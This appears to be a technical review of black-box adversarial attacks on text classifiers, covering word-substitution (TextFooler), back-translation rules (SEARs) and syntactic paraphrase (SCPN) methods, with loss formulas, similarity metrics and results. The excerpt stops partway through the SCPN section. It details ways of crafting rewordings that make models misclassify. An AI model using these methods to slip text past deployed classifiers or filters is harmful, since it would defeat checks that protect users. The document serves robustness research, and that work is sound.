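# Search spaces for black-box adversarial text: paraphrase, latent-space and learned-distribution attacks compared

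## What a black-box attack on a text classifier searches

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or sport, business and world affairs for news items. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, and many start from BERT, a Google language model that engineers train further on labelled examples of the task. They do well on ordinary text, but a small rewording can make them misclassify it. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BERT classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100%.

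The second sentence is an adversarial example, an input altered so that the classifier errs but a human reader still classifies it correctly. Researchers first described the effect in image recognition, and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits Jia and Liang with extending it to text. People build such examples to test how fragile a model is, and sometimes to train a more robust one on them.

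A black-box attacker cannot see the classifier's weights or gradients, and can only send it text and read the output. Each text sent is called a query. An attacker with the weights could compute which change to the input would do the most damage, but a black-box attacker has to generate candidate sentences and test them, so the candidates limit how well the attack can work.

### The problem stated formally

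Write F for the classifier, x for the original sentence and y for its correct class. In the formulation of Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, the attacker looks for

$$x^*_{adv} = \arg\min_{x^* \in S(x)} L(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x^*_{adv}) \neq F(x)$$

Here S(x) is a set of sentences similar in meaning to x. The loss L(x\*) is computed from the classifier's output and falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The attack searches S(x) for the sentence with the lowest loss, and counts it only if the prediction has changed.

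Nobody can write down S(x), because the sentences that mean the same as a given sentence can't be listed and the set has no sharp boundary. Every attack therefore searches the sentences it can generate instead. Even a narrow version of the set is enormous. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count the candidates when the attacker may only swap words. A text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. Ten words with five synonyms each give 60,466,175, and twenty words with fifty synonyms each give about 10^34, too many to send to a classifier one at a time.

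Morris and colleagues sorted sixteen published attacks by their goal, their constraints, the transformation that produces new text and the search method. Three parts are enough to compare attacks that share a goal. The search space is the set of candidate sentences an attack can produce from a given input. The search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. The similarity constraint is the test a candidate must pass to count as a restatement of the input. Yoo and colleagues treat this constraint as part of the search space because it rules out some candidates. This report treats it separately because an attacker can tighten it without changing how the sentences are generated.

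Suppose a classifier correctly labels the invented review "The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight" as positive. An attacker swaps words for synonyms, tries the results in random order, and keeps only candidates that score at least 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity. One candidate is "The story is thin, but the cast is a joy."

- Change the space alone, by putting a paraphrasing program in place of the synonym list, and the candidates look more like "There isn't much of a story, though the actors are a pleasure to watch."
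- Change the search method alone, by trying substitutes for "delight" before substitutes for "plot", and the attacker can reach exactly the same sentences as before, though perhaps with far fewer queries.
- Change the constraint alone, from 0.8 to 0.9, and a clumsy candidate such as "The plot is skinny, but the cast is a treat" may drop out.

Keeping track of the search space matters because loosening a constraint can raise the success rate by itself. Yoo and colleagues complain that researchers who proposed a new search method often changed the search space at the same time, so readers can't tell which change caused the improvement.

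### What the classifier sends back

Black-box attackers differ in how much they learn from a query. In the blind setting they get no reply at all, and can only write a candidate and hope. In the decision-based setting the classifier returns its label, and in the score-based setting it returns a probability for every class. (Many papers call the last two "hard-label" and "soft-label".)

Researchers disagree about which setting is realistic. Moraffah and Liu call the score-based setting the most prevalent in practice and name two commercial services that return probabilities, Microsoft Azure and MetaMind. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, say that most real-world interfaces give no confidence scores. Neither paper counts services, so the disagreement is unresolved. A decision-based attack works against both kinds of service, since anyone can read the label off the probabilities, while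 a score-based attack works only where the service returns scores. Research on the label-only case is still active, and *PivotAttack* (2026) compares its method with seven earlier ones under a limited number of queries. The limit reflects two practical concerns that Guo and colleagues mention, that queries cost money and that sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker.

When probabilities are available, the attacker needs a way to turn them into the loss L. Moraffah and Liu use the margin loss, which goes back to a family of objective functions that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried out on images. Write p_true for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class and p_rival for the highest probability that it gives to any other. The margin loss is the difference between their logarithms, floored at zero:

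$$L = \max(0,\ \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{rival}})$$

With invented probabilities for the film review, and natural logarithms, it works out as follows.

| Sentence | Probability of positive | Probability of negative | Margin loss | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | positive |
| Candidate A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | positive |
| Candidate B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 (−0.20 before the floor) | negative |

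A score-based attacker can tell that candidate A is close to changing the label and is a good place to continue from. A decision-based attacker gets "positive" for both the original and A, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other. A blind attacker does not find out that B worked. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives the general loop for a simple score-based search, which keeps a new candidate only if its loss is lower than that of the current one, and stops when the margin turns negative or the queries run out.

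A simpler loss would be the probability of the true class alone. With more than two classes, however, two rewordings can have the same true-class probability but different margin losses. Suppose two rewordings of a sports story both get 0.50 for sport, but the next most likely class gets 0.30 in the first and 0.48 in the second. The margin loss is 0.51 for the first and 0.04 for the second, which shows that the second is closer to being misclassified. How much this matters in practice is less clear, since *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) reports no difference between a margin objective and the simpler one in its own text attacks.

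The floor also gives every candidate that flips the prediction the same margin score, whether the classifier is wrong with 0.51 or 0.99 confidence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this helps with images, because once the margin term is zero, the optimisation only has to bring the altered input closer to the original. An attacker on text can get the same benefit by adding a penalty for lost similarity.

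### Why text is harder than images

An image is an array of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to notice. Carlini and Wagner could therefore measure their changes with ordinary distances, such as the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any pixel. They conceded that no such distance captures human perception perfectly, but a small enough distance guarantees that the two images look alike.

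An attacker cannot change text by imperceptibly small amounts, the way one can change an image. No word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "great", and slightly changing the vector that represents a word inside a neural network usually produces a point that corresponds to no word. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so the standard of indistinguishability used for adversarial images does not carry over directly to text. Attackers instead try to preserve the meaning of the text, which is much harder to check. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "This is not a good film" reverses the verdict, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word without changing it.

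Attacks usually get around these difficulties by changing single words and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The standard example is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It ranks the words in a text by how far deleting each one moves the prediction. Starting with the most influential and skipping function words such as "the", it collects up to fifty near-synonyms for each word, then discards those that have a different part of speech or pull the whole sentence below a similarity threshold. If any remaining substitute flips the prediction, TextFooler takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original; otherwise it takes the one that lowers the true class's probability most and moves on to the next word. Against BERT on short film reviews, this cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about one word in six and using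 an average of 166 queries. On longer reviews, averaging 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 queries. These are strong results for a simple procedure, and they make word substitution the natural baseline for more ambitious attacks. But TextFooler cannot reorder a clause or turn an active sentence into a passive one, so it tests a classifier's sensitivity to word choice and not to sentence structure.

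### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack changes the prediction. Some papers instead give the accuracy that remains after the attack, which can be converted to a success rate. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, so it fooled BERT on 74.5 of every 86 reviews BERT had classified correctly, a success rate of about 87%.

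The most common tool for measuring similarity of meaning is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, trained a network that turns a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. USE similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The more accurate version of the encoder reached a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. That score used the rescaled angle, whereas most attack papers use the plain cosine. A cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67 on the angular scale, so two thresholds that look alike may differ considerably in strictness.

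BERTScore compares words where USE compares whole sentences. In the method of Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, a language model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a vector that depends on its context. For each of the n tokens of the original, the method finds the closest token in the rewrite and records the cosine similarity of the two: m₁ for the first token, m₂ for the second, and so on. The average of these numbers is the recall:

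$$R = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}$$

Matching in the other direction gives the precision, and precision and recall combine into a single F1 score. An optional weighting makes rare words count more. The measure is useful for judging paraphrases because it can give "consumers prefer imported cars" a high score against "people like foreign cars", although the two share only one word. Moraffah and Liu use the weighted recall as their attack's similarity constraint and then evaluate the results with USE similarity, which is sensible because an attack tuned on one measure will tend to score well on it.

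Perplexity measures fluency by how well a language model, usually GPT-2, predicts the text token by token. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, and a value of 100 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely tokens. Perplexity does not measure whether the meaning has survived. "The cast is a disaster" is fluent even if the original sentence praised the cast. Guo and colleagues still use USE similarity and GPT-2 perplexity in 2026, several generations of classifiers after the ones these measures were meant for.

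The word "similar" is often used for both label preservation, which means that the new sentence still belongs to the original's class, and meaning preservation, which means that it says the same thing. If the invented review is changed to "The plot is thin, but the soundtrack is a delight", it remains positive but praises something else. A classifier that answers "negative" has made a mistake, but on a different review. A change can also preserve the meaning but not the label. Morris and colleagues, in their re-evaluation of such attacks, imagine a classifier that separates modern English from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct class.

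If an attack changes the correct class of a text, the classifier may not be making an error when it changes its label. The same re-evaluation quotes a review in which TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and it is hard to call that wrong. Jin and colleagues asked people to judge class and meaning separately. On 100 film reviews, the judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and similarity of meaning averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 stood for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar. The most useful figure would be the valid success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the attack fools the classifier with a sentence that people judge to keep the meaning.

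### Three sources of candidates

Attackers who want to rewrite whole sentences have looked for candidates in three places. Some generate paraphrases by translation, from templates or with a language model, reasoning that a true paraphrase keeps the meaning by definition. Others use a GAN (a text generator trained against a second model that learns to distinguish its output from real text). They search the lists of numbers from which the GAN produces sentences, expecting points near the original to yield natural sentences close to it. Moraffah and Liu instead fit a probability distribution over sentences to the classifier's outputs. They argue that the class probabilities can then guide how the next candidate is generated, whereas an attacker with a collection of separate paraphrases can only pick the best one already made.

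## Paraphrases made by translation, and replacement rules drawn from them

If a classifier gives different labels to two sentences that mean the same thing, at least one label is wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use this fact to attack classifiers in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. They start with a sentence that the classifier labels correctly, generate other sentences with the same meaning, and send those to the classifier until its label changes. The new label must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new sentence by hand. They call this sentence a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA.

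They wanted to debug models, so they looked for errors that ordinary users would run into. In one example, a reading-comprehension model correctly answers "What has been the result of this publicity?" but gets it wrong when a single letter is changed ("What haL been") or when the question begins with the contraction "What's been". Users are far more likely to type the contraction.

The argument works only if the sentences really do mean the same, and most of the method goes into checking that.

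### Scoring a paraphrase by translating it back

Back-translation means translating a sentence into another language and back. It produces paraphrases because languages divide up meanings differently. French uses "film" for both "movie" and "film", so "Good movie!" becomes "Bon film!" and may come back as "Good film!"

Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, used back-translation to score paraphrases as well as to produce them. Translating back from a single French sentence can't recover anything that sentence leaves out, so their model translates back from many of the most probable translations at once, in more than one language. At each step, the model uses each translation to compute a probability for every possible next English word. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the likelier translations within each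 language, and then chooses a word. Multiplying the probabilities of all the chosen words gives P(x'|x), the probability of the paraphrase x' given the original x.

Mallinson and colleagues checked these probabilities against human ratings of 26,455 pairs of words and short phrases. Their best version, which translated through German and Czech, reached a moderate rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.41 for an older statistical method. Ribeiro and colleagues translated through Portuguese and French instead, and trained on two million sentence pairs for Portuguese and one million for French. Mallinson and colleagues had 39 million pairs for French alone, so the translation models behind the attack may well have been weaker.

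P(x'|x) is also difficult to use as a measure of meaning because the probabilities of everything the model can produce from one sentence add up to 1. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share that total, so each gets a low probability. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with two short original sentences in the slides of their conference talk.

| Original | Output | Probability | Divided by the original's own probability |
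|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie (unchanged) | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good movie | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Good movie | Great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good (unchanged) | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

"Great movie" and "great" make the same change to their originals, but the raw probability of the second is twice that of the first. Dividing by the probability that the original comes back unchanged removes the difference, and both get 0.29. The semantic score is this ratio with a ceiling of 1:

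$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

The score has the advantage of reflecting fluency too. A translation system contains a language model, so it tends to give garbled English a low probability even when the right words are present.

The ceiling takes effect when a paraphrase is more probable than the original, which doesn't always mean the paraphrase is good. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, later used the same translation model and found that some sentences with extremely high ratios were nonsense full of repeated words. With the ceiling, such a sentence gets a perfect score. Thorne and colleagues discarded the top quarter of candidates, along with the bottom quarter, to address this.

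Ribeiro and colleagues set the minimum score for "the same meaning" by asking crowd workers to judge candidate adversaries and finding the cut-off that best separated the equivalent ones from the rest. The cut-off was 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. The slides give "Movie good" a probability of 0.001, or a score of about 0.003, so even that would pass. The slides' figures are only illustrative, but the threshold is clearly loose, and the quality of the results depends more on trying the highest-scoring paraphrases first than on the threshold.

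The search is very simple. Beam search builds the paraphrases word by word, keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial sentences at each step. The attacker sends the finished paraphrases to the classifier and stops when the label changes or the score drops below 0.0008. The attack needs only labels, so it is decision-based. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, a Stanford reading-group post with the same title as the paper, describes it as trial and error compared with attacks that follow gradients. That description is fair, so any success the attack has comes almost entirely from the search space.

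A model shown one picture correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" It answered "green" to four paraphrases, listed here from highest to lowest score: "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" Ribeiro and colleagues accept the first two paraphrases as equivalent and the third as close enough to be useful, but reject the last as ungrammatical.

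### From single sentences to rules

A developer with hundreds of adversaries still has to work out what they have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore turn pairs such as "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?" into semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), which are search-and-replace rules that apply to any text.

1. The program finds the shortest run of words that differs, which gives the rule What → Which.
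2. It adds the neighbouring word as context, which gives What color → Which color.
3. It swaps words for their parts of speech, which gives broader rules such as What NOUN → Which NOUN.
4. It tries each rule on a whole set of sentences and drops the rule if fewer than 90% of the results count as equivalent.

The rule What → Which fails the last test because it also produces "Which is he doing?" and "Which was I thinking?" The rule What NOUN → Which NOUN passes, since "which" is usually fine before a noun. Some rules need no context, such as movie → film, which turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!" and works in most sentences about cinema. However, the 90% is measured with the translation score, so a rule can pass because that score is wrong.

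This can leave far more rules than anyone wants to read. If a person will look at no more than B of them, the program has to pick the set R that does best on

$$\max_{|R| \le B}\ \sum_{x \in X}\ \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Here X is the set of correctly classified sentences and r(x) is the sentence x after rule r. SEA(x, r(x)) is 1 if the rewritten sentence is an adversary and 0 if it isn't. The inner maximum counts each sentence only once, using the highest-scoring rule that turns it into an adversary. Suppose every successful rewrite scores 1, and one rule works on forty sentences, a second on thirty of those forty, and a third on ten others. The best pair is the first and the third, because the second adds nothing to the first.

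Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A greedy method, which keeps adding whichever rule raises the total most, always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* (2015) gives the proof, which depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a rule never adds more to a large set than to a smaller part of that set.

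If the best total is OPT and the current total is V, adding all B rules of the best set to the current ones would bring the total to at least OPT, a gain of at least OPT − V. With diminishing returns, the B rules' separate gains add up to at least that much, so at least one rule gains (OPT − V)/B or more on its own. The greedy method picks the rule with the largest gain, so every step closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to OPT. After B steps, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap is left, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. With ten rules, it is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

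The guarantee concerns the total of the scores. It doesn't promise anything about how many of the rewritten sentences a person would accept.

Making the rules takes many queries and a lot of time, since the program has to test each rule on many sentences. Thorne and colleagues put the number of queries on the order of n² for n sentences. Generating rules from 9,999 sentences took them more than two months, compared with about a day for 1,000. Applying a finished rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film", takes no queries, so a stored list of rules works as a blind attack on the next classifier.

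### The bugs that the rules exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues tested two classifiers in detail. One answers questions about pictures by choosing among four options. The other, fastText, is a simple and fast text classifier, which they trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and tested on sentences from IMDB reviews. Neither was very accurate to begin with. The first got 44.4% of its validation questions wrong, and the second had an error rate of 22.1%.

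| Task | Rule | Example after the change | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which color is the jet?" (gray becomes white) | 3.9% |
| Picture questions | Who is → Who's, and similar | "Who's holding the baby?" (woman becomes man) | 3.3% |
| Picture questions | color → colour | "What colour is the tray?" (pink becomes green) | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | is → was | "Ray Charles was legendary" (positive becomes negative) | 4% |
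| Film reviews | movie → film | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked" (negative becomes positive) | 2% |
| Film reviews | film → movie | "Excellent movie" (positive becomes negative) | 1% |

Some of these failures have an obvious cause. All the training questions about pictures began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so the data contained no "which" questions. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the failures on "colour" come from American spelling in the data. A developer who sees the rule can often guess how to fix the model, which would be much harder from a single odd sentence.

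The percentages understate how damaging some rules are because, as Nie's reading group pointed out, they don't account for how often a rule applies. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", then a 2.2% rate for color → colour would mean that the rule made the model fail on every question it applied to.

### Trials with crowd workers and experts

In the first of two studies with people, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 correctly classified examples for each task and produced adversaries under three conditions. In the first condition, three crowd workers per example wrote their own adversaries, with ten attempts each and immediate feedback on whether the prediction had changed. The second condition used the program's highest-scoring adversary. In the third, workers chose the adversary closest in meaning to the original from the program's top five. At least ten other workers then rated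 each result from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and a median of 4 or more counted as equivalent.

| Share of examples with an adversary that people judged equivalent | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Workers write their own | 34% | 25% |
| Program's top choice | 36% | 26% |
| Workers choose from the program's top five | 45% | 33% |

The program did about as well as the workers, since gaps of one or two points are too small to be meaningful with 100 examples per task. Results were better when people chose from five of the program's candidates, so the program often generated a good paraphrase but ranked a worse one above it.

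These figures are valid success rates. They are lower than TextFooler's roughly 87% on reviews, but that figure doesn't reflect human judgements of meaning and was measured on a different classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer a comparison with HotFlip, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients. When HotFlip is limited to single-word replacements that preserve meaning, it succeeds on about 1.6% of sentiment sentences, compared with 33% for their attack. The large gap suggests that a richer search space can help an attack more than access to the classifier's gradients, but the 33% includes human selection, and the two attacks were tested on different classifiers.

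In roughly a third of the comparisons, only the workers or only the program found an acceptable adversary. The program made smaller edits, such as changing "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?". Its edits averaged 6.2 characters for picture questions and 9.0 for reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for the workers. One worker changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point", a restructuring that the translation model did not produce.

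The second study compared the program's rules with those of 26 experts, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The experts could edit validation examples, write replacement rules and see at once how many errors each rule caused. They had about 15 minutes per task to choose up to ten rules that preserved the meaning and caused as many errors as possible. Each expert then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted only those that preserved the meaning. At most ten of the accepted rules counted towards the result.

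The experts' own rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions on picture questions and 3.3% on reviews. The program's rules, after the experts had filtered them, flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Combining both sets raised these figures only slightly, to 15.7% and 12.5%. Judging the program's rules also took less time than writing new ones (10.1 minutes versus 16.9 for picture questions, and 5.4 versus 12.9 for reviews).

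This is strong evidence that the program finds damaging rules faster than a trained person can. People might still find the same rules given more time, since nobody can try nearly as many rules as the program in a quarter of an hour. The program and the experts both chose rules for the damage those rules did on validation data, so the rates on fresh text could be lower.

On average, the experts accepted 17.32 of 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of 20 for picture questions. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the review rules contain fewer part-of-speech tags and are easier to judge. Another reason may be that the wording of a review can change more without changing its label. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted is → was, which moves a statement into the past, and a rule that turns "The dialog is atrocious" into "It is atrocious", which no longer says what was atrocious. Both rules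 preserve the review's verdict and therefore its label, but it is less clear that they preserve its meaning. In a question about a picture, a small change in wording can change the right answer.

### Retraining on the rules

Ribeiro and colleagues then used the rules to repair the models. They kept the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, four for picture questions and sixteen for reviews, and applied them to the training data. They then retrained each model on the original and rewritten examples together. To test the repair, they applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had classified correctly. The error rate on these rewritten examples fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews.

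The repair hardly changed error on ordinary validation data, which went from 44.4% to 45.7% on picture questions and from 22.1% to 21.3% on reviews. Training the same model twice with different random seeds can produce differences of that size. But the test of the repair used the same rules that had gone into the training data, so a model that has learned to treat "film" like "movie" may still fail on a paraphrase that no rule covers.

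*Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020) trains a model on both altered images and paraphrases that fool it. It reports better results on clean examples than other ways of enlarging the training data. Since the images changed as well, the improvement can't be attributed to the paraphrases alone.

### Where translation fails to paraphrase

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer penalises changes of preposition too little and favours common words. Experts therefore had to reject rules such as on → in, which turns "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?", and one that produces "Where is the water bottles?" This is why the method ends with a person approving each rule. An attacker who wants thousands of sentences without supervision doesn't have that check.

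Back-translation introduces errors even when no attack is involved. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), crowd workers rated sentences that had been translated into Czech and back. They judged that 17.7% were not paraphrases and that another 17.3% were paraphrases but ungrammatical. An attack can raise the error rate, because a sentence whose meaning has drifted is more likely to change the model's prediction, and the attacker keeps the sentences that do.

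The paraphrases also stay close to the structure of the original, as the small edits in the first study suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that newer paraphrase models or GANs might produce more varied paraphrases, but they objected that text generated from a point near the original in a GAN's latent space need not have the same meaning. They considered length the most serious limit, because translation-based paraphrasing was too inaccurate for long texts. They therefore confined the method to single sentences, which ruled out the longer film reviews that TextFooler attacked.

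### What later researchers did with the rules

Some papers adopted only the first half of the method, paraphrasing by translation. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) translates sentences through Czech and Spanish, using two translation systems for variety, and looks for versions that sharply reduce a dialogue model's accuracy. Among surveys, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats the replacement rules as a way to explain a model's behaviour, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) discusses them in a review of earlier work on attacks that apply the same change to many inputs.

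In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2020) tested whether replacement rules carry over from one model to another. They used one classifier's gradients to find replacements such as good → fantastic and small → tiny, then applied them to two other classifiers without access to their internals. On Amazon reviews of electronics, one replacement per text lowered the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network, from 89.1% to 86.1%. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell only from 93% to 92%, but three replacements lowered it to 88.4%. The rules transferred, though DistilBERT, which reads each word in context, needed more replacements per text. One of the rules, first → second, is not a paraphrase.

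Thorne and colleagues gave the rules a harder test on fact-checking systems, which decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They attacked six systems with three sets of SEARs and 61 rules they wrote by hand, then inspected about 100 claims from each source. They counted a claim as correct if it was grammatical and still had the right label. To compare attacks, they multiplied the share of correct claims by the systems' average shortfall from a perfect score and called the result potency.

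| Source of claims | Average shortfall | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims, no attack | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| SEARs generated from 9,999 claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| SEARs generated from 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| SEARs from the film-review classifier | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |

By this measure, all three sets of SEARs were less potent than the unchanged claims. They made the systems fail more often, but many of the failures were on claims that were ungrammatical or no longer had the right label. A common fault was replacing "a" with "the", and some rules deleted "only". The comparison with the hand-written rules is not quite fair, because more than two-thirds of those rules negate the claim and switch its label to match.

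The film-review rules did worst, although experts had accepted most such rules in the original study. Some, including movie → film, still worked well. But a rule that changes a determiner or quantifier may preserve a review's verdict but make a factual claim false. Whether a rule preserves enough meaning depends on the task, so rules that one set of judges approved for reviews can't simply be reused for other tasks.

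Ribeiro later moved towards weaker but more reliable guarantees. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of methods for testing language models based on software testing. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the label and count how often the prediction changes. The change need not preserve the meaning. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline alters what the tweet says but shouldn't alter its sentiment. Across three commercial sentiment services and two research models, swapping place names caused failures in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases, and replacing neutral words with other neutral words did so in 9.4% to 16.2%.

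CheckList also tests paraphrase directly, on models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. When one question was a simple rewording of the other, a BERT model failed to recognise the match in 69% of cases and RoBERTa in 25%, although both scored about 91% on the standard benchmark. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) draws on CheckList to test language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

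## Paraphrases made from sentence templates and phrase by phrase

Back-translation mostly changes words and leaves sentence structure alone, so it rarely tests how a classifier handles a new word order. Iyyer's lecture slides, *Paraphrase generation* (2020), give an example from a 2017 workshop where people tried to break language models by hand. A sentiment classifier rated "American drama doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this" as positive and "Doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this American drama" as negative, although both contain the same words.

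Researchers have automated such changes either by giving a program the grammatical outline that the new sentence should have or by rewriting the original sentence one phrase at a time.

### How SCPN turns a template into a sentence

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues took the first approach in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Their program, SCPN, needed training pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. They used more than 50 million pairs, made by translating the Czech half of a Czech–English corpus into English and pairing each translation with the original English sentence. Most of these pairs have similar structures, but a collection this large contains many exceptions. One pairs "isn't that more a topic for your priest?" with a longer question that begins "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss".

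A parser then labelled the structure of every sentence. It divides a sentence into nested phrases and names each of them, so "She drove home." becomes

(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

Here S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase ("she") and VP for a verb phrase ("drove home"). The innermost labels are parts of speech, and the parse contains none of the words.

In training, SCPN receives one sentence of a pair together with the parse of the other, and learns to write the other. It writes one word at a time with an LSTM, whose internal state at step t is

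$$h_t = \text{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\ a_t;\ z_t])$$

The vector w_{t−1} represents the previous word, a_t is a weighted average of the vectors for the input sentence, and z_t is a weighted average of the vectors for the target parse. The weights change at every step, so the network can give more weight to the part of the parse it has reached. When Iyyer and colleagues removed z_t, 38.6% of the outputs had the same top-level structure as the input.

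A full parse can run to hundreds of symbols, and few people would want to write one, so SCPN accepts a template, which is the top two levels of a parse. The template of "She drove home." is S → NP VP, followed by a full stop. Templates alone gave the network too little guidance, and it lost the meaning of the input and wrote short, formulaic sentences. A second network, the parse generator, therefore expands the template into a full parse.

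1. The parser analyses the input sentence.
2. The attacker picks templates from the twenty most common ones in the training data.
3. The parse generator expands each template into a full parse, using the input's own parse as a guide.
4. The paraphrase generator writes one sentence for each full parse.
5. A filter drops outputs that share too few word sequences with the input (a minimum overlap of 0.5) or fall below 0.7 on a similarity measure trained on paraphrases.

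SCPN's outputs matched the requested template exactly in 51.6% of cases. This rose to 64.5% when the model received the true parse of the target sentence, so using the parse generator reduces control somewhat. Back-translation, which cannot take a template, matched the target's structure in 11.1% of cases.

### Tests on sentiment and entailment

Changing the sentence structure did not make the paraphrases noticeably worse than those from back-translation. Crowd workers judged that 18.3% of SCPN's filtered outputs were not paraphrases and another 19.3% were ungrammatical paraphrases. Each share was at most two percentage points higher than for back-translation in the same test, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 pairs per system.

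Iyyer and colleagues then attacked two LSTM classifiers. One predicted the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted entailment, meaning whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence, they used ten templates with SCPN and the ten most probable outputs from back-translation. They counted an input as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Workers labelled 100 adversarial examples from each system to check whether the original label was still correct.

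| Task and source of paraphrases | Inputs broken | Adversarial examples with the original label | Inputs broken after retraining | Test accuracy before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% | 83.1%, 83.0% |
| Reviews, back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% | 83.1%, 82.3% |
| Entailment, SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% | 82.1%, 82.7% |
| Entailment, back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% | 82.1%, 82.0% |

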